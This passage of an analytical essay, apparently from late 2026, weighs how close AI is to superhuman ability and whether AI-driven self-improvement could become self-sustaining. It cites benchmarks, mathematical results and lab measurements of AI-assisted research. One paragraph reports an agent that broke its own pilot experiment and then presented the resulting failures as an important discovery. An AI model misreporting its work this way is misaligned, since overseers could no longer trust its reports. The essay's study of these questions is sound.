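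In the slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. About five years later, many AI researchers felt that progress was accelerating dramatically. He attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

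## How near has machine intelligence come to the threshold since then?

Machine perception started to work in 2012, mostly through methods at least two years old. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the Toronto network missed 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

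The team trained its network with backpropagation for about six days on two graphics cards. It also used units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active, instead of at most 0.25, so corrections faded much less as they passed down through the layers. By 2015 the best entry missed 3.6 percent of the photographs, while a researcher who had practiced for the test missed about 5 percent.

### From recognizing pictures to finishing tasks

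Language took a few years longer. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network that can relate any two words in a passage, however far apart they are. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is, then mixes in information from those words in proportion. In Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", the network can use "box" to determine which kind of pen is meant. It can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

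Engineers then trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that prediction error fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing cut the error by about 11 percent. That improvement is small, but it was predictable enough to justify building much larger models. A network that can do a sum can more easily predict the last line of its working, and large models picked up arithmetic, translation and programming as a by-product.

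Training a model only to imitate text does little to make it better than the people who wrote the text. From 2024, companies added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised one model's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians from 15.6 to 71 percent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures of AI ability at about the time models trained this way appeared. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

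The last step was to let models act as agents. An agent writes a command, receives the result after a computer runs it, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Many agents can also divide up a job. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which the model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they produced an operating system that boots on a laptop.

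### The tests that skeptics set in 2008

In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, Rodney Brooks listed four abilities that any general machine intelligence would need, each at the level of a child of a certain age. He thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100.

A two-year-old can tell that soccer cleats and suede oxfords are shoes without having seen either before. Machines can now do this too, at least with ordinary photographs. The ImageNet networks did not quite do it, since they were trained on hundreds of labeled examples of every category. In 2021 OpenAI trained a network called CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the Internet with their captions. CLIP then sorted the ImageNet photographs about as accurately as a standard network from 2015, without using any of ImageNet's labeled examples.

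They have also passed the language test, which required them to converse as well as a four-year-old, handle idioms and unfinished sentences, and work out what a foreign speaker meant. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was which. When they told the model GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. A child learns from far fewer words, but Brooks's test did not cover how efficiently a machine had learned.

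Machines fall short most clearly in dexterity. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card from a table and handle unfamiliar things inside a pocket. A Google DeepMind robot tied shoelaces in 2024 after training on thousands of human demonstrations, but Brooks had already granted that a robot might manage one such skill with particular objects.

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. All nine steered it around a warehouse perfectly. But Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that they got only five dishes into a rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into a washing machine. Whenever they put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

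Even so, general-purpose models are improving quickly at this kind of work. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes how Anthropic also showed the model solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap with real robots. Part of the remaining difficulty lies in the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded every time and took 4 minutes, though a six-year-old would need only a few seconds.

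The fourth ability was an eight-year-old's grasp of what other people know. In Brooks's example, a girl sees her mother put a chocolate bar in a drawer, and her brother takes it while their mother is away. The girl understands that her mother still believes the bar is in the drawer. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did at least as well as adults on written stories of this kind, though it was worse at recognizing when someone had accidentally said something tactless.

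Models do worse when they have to identify the question themselves. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test that gave agents realistic emails, calendars and chats. In one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 percent of attempts. An eight-year-old might forget that too, but a competent personal assistant would not. Models have passed Brooks's test as he illustrated it, but they apply the skill unreliably.

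In the same report, Koch and Tononi proposed showing a machine a picture and asking for a concise description. The description should give the gist of the scene, identify the objects, and explain how they are arranged and what is causing what. They wrote that no machine came close to doing this. By 2023, GPT-4 could explain why a photograph of a phone with an oversized, outdated computer plug attached was funny, which requires most of these abilities at once. Current models describe everyday scenes well.

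Technical drawings remain hard for AI models. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) covers a test by Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis with 200 tasks drawn from 83 occupations. Each task would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one, the model must find every door or window that is inconsistent between the floor plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-story building. The best model, Fable 5.2, met 56.6 percent of the requirements on the harder criteria.

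Koch and Tononi meant their picture test to detect consciousness, but neither would now accept a good description of a picture as proof of it. Koch has since argued that, under their theory, an ordinary digital computer is not conscious whatever program it runs, because its circuits are not integrated in the right way. The test was still a fair challenge of ability in 2008, and machines have since passed it.

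### Proofs that had defeated mathematicians

These tests compare machines with children or with what any adult can see. Crossing the superhuman threshold requires outperforming the best people, and the clearest cases come from mathematics in the last months of 2026.

One of them concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers do this constantly in graphics, engineering and neural networks. The schoolbook method for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications, because the answer has *n*² entries and each entry takes *n* multiplications. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by 2³ = 8.

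If each table is cut into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen rearranged the sums so that seven are enough. The same method can multiply the blocks, and the blocks inside those. The work then grows as *n* to the power log₂7, or about 2.81, so doubling *n* makes it 7 times as large. Mathematicians spent the next half century lowering the exponent, and many expected it to eventually reach 2, the lowest value possible, since any method has to write down all *n*² entries.

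| Method or result | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before AI's result | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| AI's result, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it released a proof that no method can have a lower one, as Andreas Maier explained in an article that month. AI had therefore found the lowest possible exponent and shown that the common expectation was wrong. Outside researchers have re-proved that the faster method works, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the exponent. The figures in the table describe how work grows for very large matrices, so a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at everyday sizes.

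The matrix result was one of several. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they formalized the proof in Lean the next day. Also on November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization. That month, mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample.

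Generations of able people had worked on these problems. The best systems now surpass the best mathematicians at least some of the time at proving or refuting a clearly stated conjecture. It is harder to say how often, because companies announce successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. People also chose the questions. Mathematicians admire Riemann for stating his hypothesis even though he couldn't prove it, and none of these results tests whether a machine could pose a question as fruitful.

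### How long a task can a model finish?

Most work is not a single hard problem, so the evaluation group METR measures how much of it a model can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run models on the same ones. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form, METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The time horizon is therefore the length of task, measured in human time, that a model completes half the time.

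The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about an hour for the best model of March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's range for one 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the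 people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is not reliable performance. If we take β as 1 for illustration, the formula gives a model with a 27-hour horizon an 80 percent success rate on tasks of just under 7 hours. The limit falls to about 85 minutes for 95 percent success and about 16 minutes for 99 percent. An employer can use a worker who fails half the time only if somebody can cheaply spot the failures. Marcus also points out that the tasks are in software, so the graph doesn't measure general intelligence.

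METR has tried to include work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

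Company records show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the real tasks agents can finish are far shorter than METR's trend implies, and that their length is growing more slowly. His comparison covers only June to October for OpenAI, a short period for judging a trend. But he is probably right that the tasks are shorter, because real work involves unclear instructions and unfamiliar systems that tidy tests leave out.

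### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to ordinary employment. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, video production and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard in 2.5 percent of projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as missing parts or files that would not open.

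Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the figure from 13 months earlier. It reported about 21 percent, roughly half as much, for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2, the best system, still did worse than the freelancer in nearly three projects out of five. Even a perfect score would not reach the superhuman threshold, because each comparison was with one competent professional, not the best in the field, and the index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client.

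The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The tasks include planning research, running pilot experiments and designing graphics, and Epoch would hand a task over only to a model that met every requirement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met every requirement on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, with about 82 percent.

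A careful employee would not have made these mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Hong also found that models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious problem for an agent working alone, because it removes the agent's reason to revise.

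"None on any task" is less complete than it sounds. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing each task that machines master ensures that the test includes only tasks they haven't mastered. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, at analyzing a data center.

### Better than the best, and worse than the ordinary

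A system that can settle a decades-old problem can still misread a failed experiment. This seems odd because mental abilities tend to go together in people, so we expect someone who writes a brilliant proof to have good sense too. Models acquire their abilities differently, and a model that is strong in one skill may not be as strong in another, even a closely related one. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming.

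Much of the difference between models' performance in mathematics and in professional work arises because proofs can be checked automatically. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. If a program can recognize a correct proof, 500 attempts give a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99 percent, chance of at least one, and the failures waste only computing time. Now suppose a consultant's report has 20 parts, the model has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, and nothing can check them automatically. The chance that the whole report is right is only 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent.

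Training also depends on checking, because reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt. A computer can judge millions of proofs or programs a day, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and experts may never agree on whether a graphic is clear. Much of what professionals know about such things is also unwritten. An Epoch designer learns what colleagues want by having cluttered charts sent back, whereas Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style to work from and still put too much into one graph.

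The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes similar lapses in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. When he asked Fable 5.2 for an original piece of research, the model found that new company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. He judged the work better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He also had it build a website about a literature course known for its difficulty, and the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself.

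Mollick judged AI to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. By that assessment, AI had not reached the superhuman threshold, which is higher because it requires comparison with the best humans rather than most experts, and in practically every intellectual field rather than on most tasks.

"Practically every" also means that a system's weakest fields determine when it crosses the threshold, even if it is far ahead in mathematics. Being unable to unload laundry doesn't count against it, because dexterity is not an intellectual field, although surgery and laboratory science depend on it. But Bostrom's 1998 list included general wisdom and social skills, which are close to what Epoch, Mollick and Zvi found lacking. The number of weak fields is shrinking, and a single improvement, such as noticing its own mistakes, might fix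 many of them at once. The remaining progress could therefore take much less time than counting them suggests.

As of early December 2026, no public model has crossed the threshold. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, and one of these, rather than Fable 5.2, found the counterexample for the invariant subspace problem. The public scores therefore understate how near the best systems are to the threshold, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

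## Which route can build fastest on its own gains?

Machines have come closest to the superhuman threshold, but how far any route goes after that depends on whether each gain helps produce the next, and how soon. A simple model with two numbers makes the routes easier to compare.

### How much each gain adds, and how long it takes

Suppose that each unit of gain in intelligence produces *k* further units in the next round of improvement. An initial gain of 1 leads to a gain of *k*, then *k*², then *k*³. If *k* is below 1, these add up to

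1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. The self-sustaining threshold is *k* = 1, where every round adds another whole unit and the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

The other number is the time per round. A change to a child's genes can help produce the next improvement only after the child has grown up and trained as a researcher. That takes about 25 years, so 50 years allows two rounds. A new AI model takes months, and at six months each, 50 years allows 100 rounds. Institutions and networks fall in between, and a guess of five years per round allows ten. The table gives the total gain after 50 years, including the initial unit.

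| *k* | People, 2 rounds | Networks, 10 rounds | AI models, 100 rounds | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 18.5 | about 152,000 | No limit |

Nobody has measured *k* for any of the three routes, and it may change from one round to the next. The table only shows what would follow from different values. If *k* is 0.5, machines reach their limit sooner than people do, but the limit is low and people get most of the way there too. Fast rounds make an enormous difference only when *k* is close to 1 or above it. A slow route with a high *k* would eventually overtake a fast one with a low *k*, but people with a *k* of 1.1 would need seven rounds, or 175 years, to pass machines with a *k* of 0.9.

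Iterated embryo selection could fit ten rounds of selection into five years. The ten rounds amount to one large gain, however, because the resulting children cannot contribute to research on the next one until they are adults.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why timing matters. In the reactor, *k* was the number of new neutrons each neutron led to, and Fermi raised it to 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons took more than a thousand rounds, or two minutes, to double. It was this slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006,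 the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky used uranium only as an analogy for minds. Fermi could control the reactor because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate its neutron multiplication factor, *k*, in advance, and nobody understands intelligence that well.

### What determines *k*

In his 2014 book, Bostrom split the problem into two parts:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

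Optimization power is how much skilled design effort goes into improving a system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system.

Suppose a system past that point supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel out and the system improves at a steady rate (*k* = 1). If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, improvement slows.

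Chalmers's argument for going from AI+ to AI++ relies on much the same condition. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and described three ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish so that each generation improves less than the last, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

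The thesis only has to hold until the goal is reached. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. That would take machines about 25 years at six months per generation, while humans, at 25 years per generation, would need more than 1,200 years.

The value of *k* depends on the scale. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 300 and 400 on some test. Each gain is 100 points, so *k* is 1. On a scale that counts doublings, the same gains are 1, 0.58 and 0.42, and appear to shrink. Chalmers accepted that almost any measure for which the argument works can be rescaled into one for which it fails. He therefore also stated the argument with intelligence replaced by any ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, perhaps programming. Other abilities would then grow to the extent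 that they correlate with it, which seems likelier for science than for wisdom.

Yudkowsky described how widely estimates of the returns could vary. In a pessimistic case, results grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, because there are so many possibilities to search and the easy discoveries come first. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce about 10 units of improvement, and putting those 10 back in as extra work adds only 0.014 units more. Even millions of copies of a genius would then achieve little more than a single copy would.

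On the other side, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability did not require exponentially more evolution. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection, while engineers search for improvements differently and may run into different obstacles.

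### Why machines might have the highest *k*

For thousands of years, people have used their discoveries to make more discoveries. Farming supported cities, cities supported science, and science produced computers. But Yudkowsky observed that nobody could use these discoveries to enlarge their own brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. A machine could make all these changes to itself, so he expected it to advance much faster than humanity has.

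Copying may be machine intelligence's greatest advantage. Training a second human expert takes as long as training the first, but a second copy of a trained model needs only a computer to run on. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that by August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. Any improvement to the underlying model can reach all of them at once.

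A company can also give a model more processors, whereas the skull limits the size of a human brain. Faster processors shorten the thinking part of every round of improvement, though they can't shorten an experiment that depends on something outside the computer.

AI programs have proved harder to edit than writers in the 2000s expected. Those writers often imagined a program that rewrites its own source code. Today's models consist mostly of learned connection strengths that engineers only partly understand, so they usually improve a model by changing the training method and training a new one. This takes weeks or months rather than the hours in Bostrom's fastest scenario. Still, engineers can test a change on a copy and delete the copy if it fails, an option biotechnologists don't have with a child.

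Anthropic's recent models give some idea of how long each round of improvement takes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A model finished in September can hardly have helped much with one finished in October, so each round takes longer than the gaps between these models, and six months is a reasonable guess.

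These advantages don't apply equally to every kind of machine. Chalmers called a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems, and he expected learning algorithms to qualify. Whole brain emulation doesn't qualify on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. It would help indirectly, through faster hardware, large teams of emulated researchers and experiments on the emulations.

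### Networks that improve networks

A better network can help people build an even better one. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, made this a strategy in the 1960s and called it bootstrapping. His laboratory in California did its own work with the tools it was developing, so that each improvement would speed up the next.

Economists have studied whether research as a whole behaves this way. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that progress per researcher across the American economy halves about every 13 years. Progress continued at a fairly steady pace only because the number of researchers kept rising.

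The Internet spread during the second half of the period they studied without reversing the decline. It may well have slowed the decline, since nobody knows how research would have gone without email and online journals. But if better communication had pushed *k* above 1 for the world's researchers, their output per person should have risen.

### Pearce's case for biology

The estimate of 25 years per round assumes that each round of genetic improvement requires a new generation of children. Pearce rejected this assumption because he expected adults to edit their own genes, first one at a time and eventually hundreds together, with specialized AI programs helping them find the faults. People made more intelligent in this way would understand the genome better and could design better edits for themselves without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

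Part of this has become more plausible since 2012. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and often fatal liver disease with a base editor made for his mutation. A team had designed and tested the editor in about six months. It changed cells in his body and appeared to reduce his symptoms.

Editing genes to raise intelligence would be far harder. The liver readily takes up injected particles, but the brain has a barrier that keeps most of them out, and an edit would have to reach billions of neurons to matter. The viruses that can deliver genes to the brain have little room for cargo, and the immune system often blocks a second dose, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on repeated rounds. Many of the variants linked to intelligence also probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them at age 30 might have little effect.

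Even if all this were solved, researchers would have to test whether each edit was safe and raised intelligence, which takes years. At five to ten years per round, they could complete five to ten rounds in 50 years, several times more than if they waited for a new generation of children each time, but far fewer than machines would get. More intelligent biologists would plan better trials, but they couldn't make cells grow faster or side effects appear sooner, which limits how much each gain would help produce the next.

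Pearce's argument shows that biological self-improvement is possible in principle and that generation time is not a fixed limit, but it gives no reason to expect a *k* above 1. He also relies on AI to find the faults in the human genome, which weakens the contrast with machines, because programs good enough to do that would probably be helping to improve AI as well. Chalmers thought that slow neurons and the brain's architecture would eventually hold back anyone who kept a biological core. He seems right to conclude that enhancement of this kind is "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion.

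### Objections to runaway machine improvement

Hawkins objected that a better design is not yet a more capable mind, because intelligence also needs experience. A newly designed machine would have to learn about the world, where events would happen no faster than before. Copying answers much of this objection, because every copy can have what one model learns. Machines can also gain experience at computer speed wherever a program can check the result, as it can with proofs and code. The objection remains strong for knowledge that only time can supply, such as what a drug does over decades of use, an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI research is closer to code than to medicine, so a lack of experience probably won't stop machines from improving AI, but it may stop them from becoming equally good at everything else.

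Hanson raised a different doubt in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people and firms, so a single project is unlikely to improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. In Yudkowsky's version of this view, one AI would contribute only a tiny fraction as much to progress in computer science as an economy of seven billion people, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed this version.

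Events so far fit Hanson's expectation fairly well. Several companies remain close competitors, and Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google's latest models compete with its rivals' at the top of industry benchmarks. But Hanson's argument is mostly about whether one project will pull ahead. The whole industry could pass the self-sustaining threshold together, with discoveries spreading from firm to firm. Hanson himself predicted rapid growth, with an economy that has machine workers doubling in size every month to every year.

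The most practical objection is that progress also depends on chips and experiments. An idea for a better training method is worth little until researchers have tested it on many processors, and more intelligent researchers would still have to wait for access to them. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, electricity and data connections among the things that could become the limit on progress, instead of intelligence. In a survey described by OpenAI, the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, but their answers suggest that they value the agents highly and still want most of their computing.

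The usual reply is that better software gets more out of existing chips. In one Anthropic test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups in real training, where engineers have already removed most of the waste.

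In the analogy with Fermi's reactor, new software is like the prompt neutrons, because a company can use it almost immediately, while new chip factories are like the delayed ones. If software alone gives a *k* of 0.9 and new chips add another 0.2, improvement is self-sustaining, but its pace is limited by how quickly factories can be built. A scenario of weeks or hours requires software alone to reach a *k* of 1.

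### What companies measured in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models contribute to building new ones. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

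The rise was probably real, though 26 percent is a rough figure. Anthropic estimated it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI.

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person's input. It also reports that an index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase in pace was not statistically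 significant. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing. Google's data therefore don't show a speed-up, though they don't rule out a modest one.

Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's part in improving AI was driving the recent jump in its models' abilities. His remarks and the October report can both be true, because Google had released another model, Neon, in the meantime, and AI could also be doing much useful work that only makes up for research getting harder. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview included no figure for the size of the effect, so the October data are better evidence until Google publishes one.

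The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They reported in November that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though they were very uncertain about that estimate. They saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this forecast because they had changed their minds several times.

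Readers have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other kinds of work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

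### Why a large share of the work can bring a small speed-up

If AI speeds up only some of the steps in a project, the remaining steps limit the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Even if the 26 percent of work that Claude led took no time at all, the other 74 percent would remain, and the overall speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Modest help with nearly all the work would give a larger speed-up, such as 1.82 if 90 percent of it became twice as fast. That, and the further improvement in Anthropic's models by October, may explain how METR's figure could be higher than the 26 percent suggests.

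The same law explains how AI could write most of Google's code without clearly speeding up its research. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model. Making that step ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.37 times as fast. The extra code can also create new delays. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work, such as cleaning up old problems, is also work nobody would have done otherwise.

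People's own impressions are an even worse guide. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 trial, summarized in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Those tools are long out of date, but people probably still misjudge their own speed.

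Deciding what to try next is the part of research where people still contribute most, and models are getting better at it. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done. A Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51 percent. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time.

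Faster progress is also different from self-sustaining progress. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress in every round, and each unit of progress adds *k* more in the next round. Progress then settles at 1/(1 − *k*) units per round, so a lab that moves twice as fast as it would without AI has a *k* of only 0.5. If its researchers stopped work, improvement would fade. On METR's central figures, this calculation gives Anthropic a *k* of about 0.4. This is only an illustration, because the company's pace may still be rising and nobody knows whether points on its index are the right units. But the same formula shows that progress could speed up sharply if models took over more of the work. Raising *k* from 0.4 to 0.5 would make progress 20 percent faster, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would double its pace.

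## Do the three routes compete, or do they depend on one another?

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, but they were trained mostly on text and pictures made by people. The machine route has depended on the Internet route for much of this material.

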